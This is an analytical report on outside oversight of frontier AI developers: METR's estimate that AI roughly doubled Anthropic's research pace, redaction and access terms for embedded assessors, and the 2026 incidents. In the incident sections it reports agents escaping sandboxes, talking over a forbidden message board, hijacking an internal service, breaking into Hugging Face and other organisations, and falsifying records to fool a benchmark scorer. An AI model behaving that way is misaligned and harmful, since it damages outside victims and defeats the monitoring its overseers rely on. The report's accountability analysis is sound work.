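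| What METR estimated | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | From about 1.3 to about 3 times |

The confidence interval is well above 1, so random variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Under one alternative analysis the growth rate barely changed (1.1 times), and under another it nearly tripled. METR's conclusion of "around twice", with high uncertainty, is therefore a better summary than 1.9, which looks more precise than it is.

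Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes the latest part of the trend harder to measure. In the formula above, with a set to 1, improving from 50% to 52% raises the estimated capability by 0.08, while improving from 97% to 99% raises it by 1.1, 14 times as much. Near the top, a few badly written questions can therefore noticeably raise or lower a model's estimated capability.

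Even a perfect index would leave out a lot, because the benchmarks consist of tasks with clear goals and results that can be graded. METR is uncertain how closely progress on these tasks tracks progress on messier work. The pilot supports this caution, since agents were strongest where results were easy to check.

### Why other developers' models lower the figure

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the increase fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. The lower estimate is just below the 95% interval for Anthropic alone, which is another sign that the interval understates the uncertainty.

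In the example above, if the earlier rate had been 13.6 points a year instead of 10, recent growth of 19 points a year would be 1.4 times that rate. A different estimate of the earlier rate could therefore produce the whole gap, even if everyone agreed on how fast models were improving now.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two interpretations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. In that case the true acceleration would be closer to 1.4. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic did. Their scores would then be a less reliable measure of what the models could do, and Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide to its progress.

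The mix of released and unreleased models may also matter. METR had scores for Anthropic's internal models. If it had scores only for other developers' public models, the wider comparison would leave out those developers' latest progress, and 1.4 could be too low for the industry.

These explanations can all be partly true. The 1.9 figure is probably more relevant to the pace of research inside Anthropic, because it comes from tracking one company's models over time. Applying it to Google or Meta would be a mistake, because nobody has published a similar study of either company.

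### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's models could improve faster because it hired more researchers, bought more chips or had a good idea. METR reviewed Anthropic's staffing and computing data and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a larger share than in late 2025.

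The 80% refers to the increase in the pace of Anthropic's progress, not to all of its progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. If the pace rose only to 1.4, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast. Even if METR is right about the 80%, these results imply quite different views of how much AI has already changed research.

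Outsiders can check very little of this part of the assessment. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Even the full text might not settle whether AI caused most of it, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it.

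METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. So far, the speed-up seems to come mainly from people working with AI. This supports METR's earlier objection to Anthropic's February risk report, which was that research can speed up a great deal without full automation.

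METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. It says its overall estimate could be too low if automation is closer than it appears, or too high if factors other than AI matter more than it thinks. Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers can't judge whether METR overlooked a bottleneck. A record of METR's past predictions would help readers judge the forecast, but assessments of this kind are too new to have one.

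### What these assessments added to the public record

Before the pilot, the public could read each company's description of its internal models, but no outsider had tested four competitors' best internal models during the same period and published a joint judgement. METR's use of privately reported incidents also mattered because a company's system card can describe how its own model misbehaved but can't show whether competitors had similar problems they didn't disclose.

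The Anthropic assessment helped to answer whether the rate of progress has changed, which is unclear from released models alone. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. Including the internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

In the earlier example, the index normally grows by 10 points a year. Either a one-time jump of 9 points or steady growth at 1.9 times the old rate would raise it by 19 points in a year. An observer who sees only one model before the jump and another at the end of the year can't tell which happened. After two years, the index would have risen by 29 points with the jump and 38 with the faster growth. Evaluators with access to internal models get extra measurements after the jump, so they can notice the difference sooner than people who have to wait for releases.

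METR mostly added an outside judgement that the acceleration was real, that training compute did not explain it and that AI probably did. Its number was less new. Mowshowitz says that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9, which is a small change compared with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's unexpected conclusion is slightly reassuring, since evaluators can be too quick to accept evidence for what they already believe. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thought those who were had paid too little attention to what the companies had been saying.

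The assessment also let outsiders draw a conclusion before Anthropic announced it. On 6 November Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted text, compared METR's findings with Anthropic's safety policy and judged that the company had already crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic's amended S-1 followed four days later, but it relied on expected progress and so did not confirm all of Cotra's reasoning.

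Forecasters and regulators would need finer detail to use the result well. METR published a combined estimate, without separate figures for the stages of model training or forecasts for future models. If AI has sped up reinforcement learning fourfold and pretraining hardly at all, for example, the next advance in pretraining could matter far more than we would expect from the combined estimate. Anthropic's staff may know which stage is holding them back, but the public can't tell from the published figure.

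## The terms on which outside assessors see and publish

Anthropic could keep METR's more detailed figures out of the public report because their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information. What the public learns from an outside assessor also depends on contract terms covering what the assessor may examine, whether it may report what staff say, who sees the draft, and whether the company can pull out. Under these terms, an honest assessor can still publish a finding that looks weaker, or rests on less evidence, than the one it reached in private.

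### From approval to redaction

Some contracts let the developer decide whether anything comes out at all. Others only let it remove certain facts.

| Work | What the company could do | What readers learned about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Approve or refuse each publication | Depended on the report |
| METR's four-company pilot, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave before approving any | METR noted cuts only if it thought them highly relevant |
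| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | There were none |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the November study, yet it cut nothing from the review and a great deal from the study. The likely reason is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal risk report for the review, while METR's team for the study had data on training and computing power that a rival could use. A statement that a company made no redactions may therefore mean only that the assessor saw little worth hiding.

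A company that may remove anything non-public from an assessor's report can remove a finding because it is embarrassing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a narrow right to redact sensitive information, with the evaluator keeping editorial control. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research comes close to this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Even under the narrow rule, a company could justify removing an unfavourable fact that is also sensitive. For example, publishing the share of AI agents' work that no monitor covers would help an attacker as well as embarrass the company.

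Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its wide right just to avoid embarrassment. According to Brinsa, it let METR reveal that its private estimate of the speed-up from AI was closer to a factor of 2 than its public wording suggested. That is good evidence that Anthropic acted in good faith in this case, but the contract did not require it to.

### What a redaction statement is worth

A redaction statement is an evaluator's public account of whether any redactions mattered to its conclusions. METR's statement on the November study is unusually informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could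 not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

Without that statement, readers would have taken the published evidence as METR's whole case and might have dismissed the conclusion as poorly supported. METR's freedom to state its main conclusions about risk mattered just as much. If Anthropic could have edited those too, readers would have learned from the statement that important evidence was missing, but not what METR had concluded from it.

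Readers still have to trust METR's judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement calls on hard scientific questions. Redactions fall further short of this standard when the hidden evidence is more ambiguous. If a company hides a log in which agents switched off a monitor three times, any competent assessor would count three, and readers lose little by not seeing it. The evidence behind METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was much more ambiguous. Another evaluator with the same files might have guessed 50%, and readers have no way to find out.

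Cotra also points out that if evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones, which makes it easier for companies to hire the friendly ones. She thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion came fairly close to her standard, even though METR did not share its prompts or code. A company that can't publish its evidence could at least show it to a second evaluator, who could then say publicly whether they agreed with the first.

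Another difficulty is deciding which cuts are important enough to mention. In the four-company pilot, METR called this a subjective judgement. Companies removed several details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not flag these cuts because it did not consider the details important enough to its conclusions.

Removing many minor details from a report can withhold significant evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's monitoring has a serious gap, and the company removes ten details, each 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the gap exists as if it doesn't. One such detail would raise the reader's estimate only to about 12%, so an assessor considering each detail separately could reasonably call it unimportant. If the details are independent, all ten together would raise the estimate to 41%. The problem is greater for readers who rely on the published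 facts than for METR, which saw the details before the companies removed them and could take them into account in its conclusions.

An evaluator can help such readers by marking each claim that depends on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February report, tried to do this. The private evidence included five passages missing from the public report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

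### Leaving without notice

Companies in the pilot could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, and this could distort a report. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, three have poor monitoring, and two of those three leave when they see how it is going. The report then covers eight companies, only one of which has poor monitoring. Readers would put the rate at 12.5%, when it was 30% among the companies that joined. If the assessor could name the two that left, readers would at least know which companies to suspect.

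A silent exit can also affect what an assessor writes about the companies that stay. If the assessor fights hard over one redaction, the company could withdraw all its evidence. METR acknowledges that it offered the exit partly because it needed good working relationships, and that this need also made it slower to object to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but it slants a report unless the assessor is equally strict about flattering claims.

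METR may have had little choice but to let companies withdraw. It was asking four competitors to join a process that nobody had tried before, and some might have refused without that option. Future assessors could make withdrawals easier to notice by announcing the participants at the start.

The companies had less power over the final text. METR sent them a draft one week before publication to notify them, but they had no right to block the report. METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Sharing a draft lets a company correct mistakes, but also gives it time to lobby for gentler wording.

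### "Employee-like access"

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Until autumn 2026, frontier developers had hosted only two brief trials of this arrangement. Charnock and colleagues report that in March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. They could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also could not query the model involved, so they could not rerun the situation with one detail changed to find out why the model acted as it did.

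In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies made a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, its signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording leaves out access and publication, so a company could arguably keep the pledge by commissioning an ordinary pre-release test.

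On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. METR's heavily redacted study came out three weeks later. It had begun in August, so it didn't test the new arrangement, but it shows that giving an assessor better access doesn't guarantee that the public will see more evidence. An assessor with deeper access will see more trade secrets, so the company will want to remove more from the published report.

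OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The table draws on three accounts of the agreements: Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

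| Assessor | Task | Length or extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, after any redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by looking inside the models | A continuing collaboration, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Findings as the work progresses |
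| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitors | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only |

The restriction on Transluce matters most for what outsiders can learn about internal use. Its staff will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about it. If they found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and failed on the internal one, the public report could include only the finding about released models. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company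 should read the finding about the internal model.

The scope of each assessment also limits what its results can show. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but its first assessment won't cover a problem that arose in a different run. Finding no problems in that one run would not show that OpenAI's models in general are free of them.

### The pledge and the terms

Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise"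 that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitment under the accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Starting small is reasonable when outsiders handle such material, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. The claim that there are no standards is also only partly true, since the AI Evaluator Forum has published one for evaluators' minimum operating conditions,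 which Transluce will use to document its own conditions.

Apollo also accepted less access than it had asked for. On 29 September it had argued that meaningful external testing required access equivalent to an employee's. The next day, it warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Seven weeks later it agreed to more limited access. In return it got what *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has a similar right and plans to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. These rights should at least let readers tell whether an assessor looked and found nothing or was unable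 to look.

### What staff tell an assessor

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in March. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs, or get an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

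The rule guards against publishing one person's mistake as a finding about the company. It does little harm when there are logs to check, but much more when the only evidence is somebody's memory of, for example, a manager saying in a meeting that a safety test could wait until after the launch. In that case, OpenAI decides whether readers hear about the remark. If it declines to attest, readers may learn only that Apollo could not confirm something, without knowing whether it was a damaging fact or a false rumour.

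OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. An employee who wants to report a problem must therefore first let her employer know that she is talking, and California's whistleblower law doesn't protect what she tells an evaluator. The people with the most worrying information may be the least willing to share it. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. But Von Arx says that assessors need employees to point out their blind spots, and they can hardly ask to interview someone about a problem they have never heard of.

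### Payment, equity and later jobs

An assessor might also soften a finding to protect its income. Like METR at Anthropic, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve because assessors need the company's permission to work inside it, so even unpaid assessors have a reason to want to be invited back.

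Goodfire's position is less clear. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned this down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Refusing so much money suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its owners also know how much OpenAI's interest could be worth to them. Readers should probably treat what Goodfire publishes as research done with OpenAI rather than as an audit.

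Each member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a company could stretch them to keep out a well-informed critic. Publishing the number of people it rejected, with the general reasons, would make that harder.

OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods, which restrict where assessors can work for some time after an assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest these to protect trade secrets, since someone who has seen how one developer trains its models would be valuable to a rival. A cooling-off period that also covers jobs at the assessed company would protect the findings, because an assessor who hopes to work there soon has a reason to be lenient. But few people are qualified to judge a frontier training run, and some of them will turn the work down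 if it shuts them out of the companies most likely to hire them.

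## Incidents that reach the outside world

Outside assessors see what a company agrees to show them. But sometimes a model does damage outside the company, and the people affected notice. This is how the public learned in July 2026 about an OpenAI model that the company had never planned to release.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion came out

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents have to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some of them got online, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

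| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in an internal service for installing software |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents doing the same during ExploitGym; on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
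| 5 July | After the service fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI about strange activity in its own systems |
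| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company again; the two compare evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model the system used. The company had already reported the attack to the police. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

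In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement did not mention the warning signs staff had seen in May, June and early July. OpenAI also blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", a term that suggests a product due for release. A week later it explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By then Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its statement, as Fortune (2026) noted. OpenAI gave fuller accounts at a security conference on 5 August and in its report three weeks later.

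The public now knows that a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype for research, and that the company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. No system card would have covered the prototype. A second unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July. OpenAI also revealed that it had monitored models' reasoning mostly when staff used them for coding, and much less during research and testing. Outsiders would probably not have learned any of this without the accident.

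### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards in May and most of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the benchmark had contributed. It could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded, so the missed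 warnings were outside its scope.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had first said that they were after the solutions, but the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They suspected that the scorer might also check how they got those answers, which OpenAI's version did not do.

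Agents also falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this technique, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer rather than people.

Critics objected that METR could not run the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They also objected that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read the transcripts. METR's report supports the second objection. In one case, an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to malicious code it was submitting to Hugging Face, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the summaries but was not confident it would have caught them.

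METR answered that people could not have analysed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in the time available. Staff checked samples by hand, and METR said it was less confident in its conclusions than it would be about a simpler incident. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the prototype either, because the company had locked it away. OpenAI had good reason to keep the model out of ordinary research, but less reason to keep it from the people investigating what it did.

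METR checked whether it had the full set of transcripts. OpenAI first gave it about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI added almost 1,200 from agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Its figures for the size of the incident are therefore more reliable than its account of the agents' motives, which depends more on AI summaries. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, the information that someone studying internal use would most want.

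### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. By the time Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

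In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the attack only weeks or months later, through its own search. Another incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic later described as roughly equal to Mythos 5, so it was probably not the stronger Model 2.

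While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its AI-run search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had found no other cases as severe.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. In September it revised that explanation, concluding that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that its behaviour had been reckless. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Such revisions are likely when a company publishes within days, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did.

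Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when they happened. The first agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. On 5 December, METR's front page listed its Hugging Face investigation but no report on these incidents.

### What counts as one incident

On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Anthropic had reported four incidents less than three weeks earlier. Some of the incidents under investigation involved government websites, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026).

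Both numbers could be right. Anthropic counted only cases where Claude got into someone else's systems without permission, and its wider search ruled out only further cases of similar or greater severity. The larger number covers more than one company and includes cases still under investigation, some of which may turn out to be minor incidents, duplicates or false alarms.

Incident totals also depend heavily on the unit of counting. The Hugging Face intrusion was one incident involving 700 agents, and Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 10 runs with unauthorised actions in its July tests, while Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gave the institute's total as 19 actions.

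According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said in September that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, including behaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident. Outsiders therefore can't use "tens of thousands" to measure how dangerous the models are, or compare it with a later total. They need to know what the companies counted and how many runs they searched. Anthropic's first search found attacks in about one run in 23,500, which is more informative than "three incidents". Even that rate applies only to its hacking tests, and all the incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner.

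### Why outsiders see only some failures

| Event | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Message board inside OpenAI, from 12 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | August |
| Claude's attacks on three organisations, from April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude's attack in January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September |
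| About 18,000 agent posts on a German wiki | Outside researchers | 4 September |

OpenAI's agents had been communicating through a forbidden channel and accessing the internet for weeks before they attacked another company, Hugging Face. They had also disabled one of OpenAI's internal services. The public heard about the attack within days, but learned of the earlier behaviour only after about twelve weeks, once OpenAI had to explain the attack.

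Outsiders are most likely to hear about a failure when it harms someone outside the company who can detect it. This makes hacking look like a larger share of failures than it is. If an internal model quietly distorts a safety experiment or adds a weakness to its successor's code, nobody outside has a broken system to investigate, and staff may not notice either.

A victim that notices an attack may still not know who was responsible. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and the address of one of OpenAI's servers appeared in its investigation. But the companies made the connection only after OpenAI got in touch about the credentials.

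Incidents can also become public when agents leave evidence on a public website. Researchers at Nightingale found messages on the German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident. The researchers could not see the message board inside OpenAI.

### What a quiet period tells outsiders

Suppose each internal incident has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that any one stays hidden is then 95%, and if 20 incidents are independent, the chance that all of them do is:

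0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a company had 20 incidents, there would therefore be a 36% chance that outsiders heard about none of them. Someone who initially thought 20 incidents and no incidents were equally likely should still put the chance of 20 at about 26% after hearing about none (0.36 ÷ 1.36). Even with 58 incidents, there would be about a 5% chance that outsiders heard about none.

Nobody knows the true chance that an incident becomes public, and incidents do not become public independently of one another. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had announced an incident. For example, there might be no searches and no disclosures in nine years out of ten, while in the tenth a scandal leads to searches that have a 50% chance of revealing each incident. On average, each incident would still have a 5% chance of becoming public, but the chance of hearing nothing in a given year would be at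 least 90%. The many disclosures between July and September 2026 are poor evidence that models became more dangerous that summer, because companies had also started looking and one of the incidents they found was from January.

Leaving aside disclosure by victims, the 5% chance that an incident becomes public depends on three steps. Someone has to notice the incident, someone has to recognise that it matters, and the company has to publish it. If the chances are 50%, 50% and 20%, the chance of all three is 5%. Perfect detection would raise this only to 10%, and 20 incidents would still have a 12% chance of all staying hidden. If detection stayed at 50% but the company published 80% of the incidents it recognised, the overall chance would be 20%, and the chance of all 20 staying hidden would fall to about 1%.

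OpenAI is working on the first two steps. It plans to monitor the reasoning of all models connected to tools and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In May and June, by contrast, some staff knew what the agents were doing, but those who later handled the security response did not understand how much this activity mattered.

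Both companies have also promised to make publication more predictable. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports about its models' behaviour and when. OpenAI said in September that it would share a reporting framework within weeks. Such criteria could cover incidents without a victim, which the state incident-reporting laws mostly leave out.

Better investigations would help outsiders learn from the incidents that become public. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work. OpenAI excluded both tasks from METR's investigation in the summer. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

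Companies could also search their records on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a scandal, and publish the results even when they find nothing. A report of no incidents would be much stronger evidence of safety than silence if the company disclosed how many runs it searched, what it looked for, and how many planted test cases the search caught.

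## Inferring internal capability from public signals

Developers release new models every few months, and anyone can test them, whereas incidents come to light irregularly. If released models improve at a steady rate, outsiders can use that rate to estimate the capability of the next model, which staff may already be using. Outsiders have to guess how far ahead the internal model is, but they don't need a leak or the company's help.

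### What a head start is worth

In spring 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models, the length of task they complete half the time, was doubling every 105 days. If it doubles every D days and an internal model is L days ahead of the best public one, the internal model's time horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Assuming a doubling time of 105 days, a six-week lead multiplies the length of the tasks a model can do by 2^(42/105), or about 1.3, and a six-month lead multiplies it by about 3.3. If the best public model can do 12-hour tasks, a model six weeks ahead can do 16-hour tasks and a model six months ahead can do 40-hour tasks.

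The result depends on which doubling time one uses.

| Doubling time | Six-week lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days, roughly the pace from 2019 through 2025 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 105 days, METR's estimate in spring 2026 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 55 days, if time horizons have since sped up as much as Anthropic's capability index | 1.7 | 9.9 |

The slowest pace comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, where Cotra (2026) wrote that time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. The fastest is hypothetical. It applies METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast, and is probably too fast for public models in general. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's (MCI) had broken from its trend by early December. So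 105 days is still a reasonable guess, though METR is finding it harder to check. Its latest update on public models is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Measurement error affects doubling times less than it affects time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The formula uses only the doubling time, D, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the result. With a 10% error in D, the factor for a six-month lead is between 3.0 and 3.8.

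Uncertainty about L matters much more. For Mythos Preview, L was 42 days counting from wide use by staff to the announcement, but more than three months, or about one doubling, counting to the day ordinary customers could use a model of that class. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. L also falls whenever a company releases a model and grows again until the next release, and outsiders usually learn the dates afterwards, if at all.

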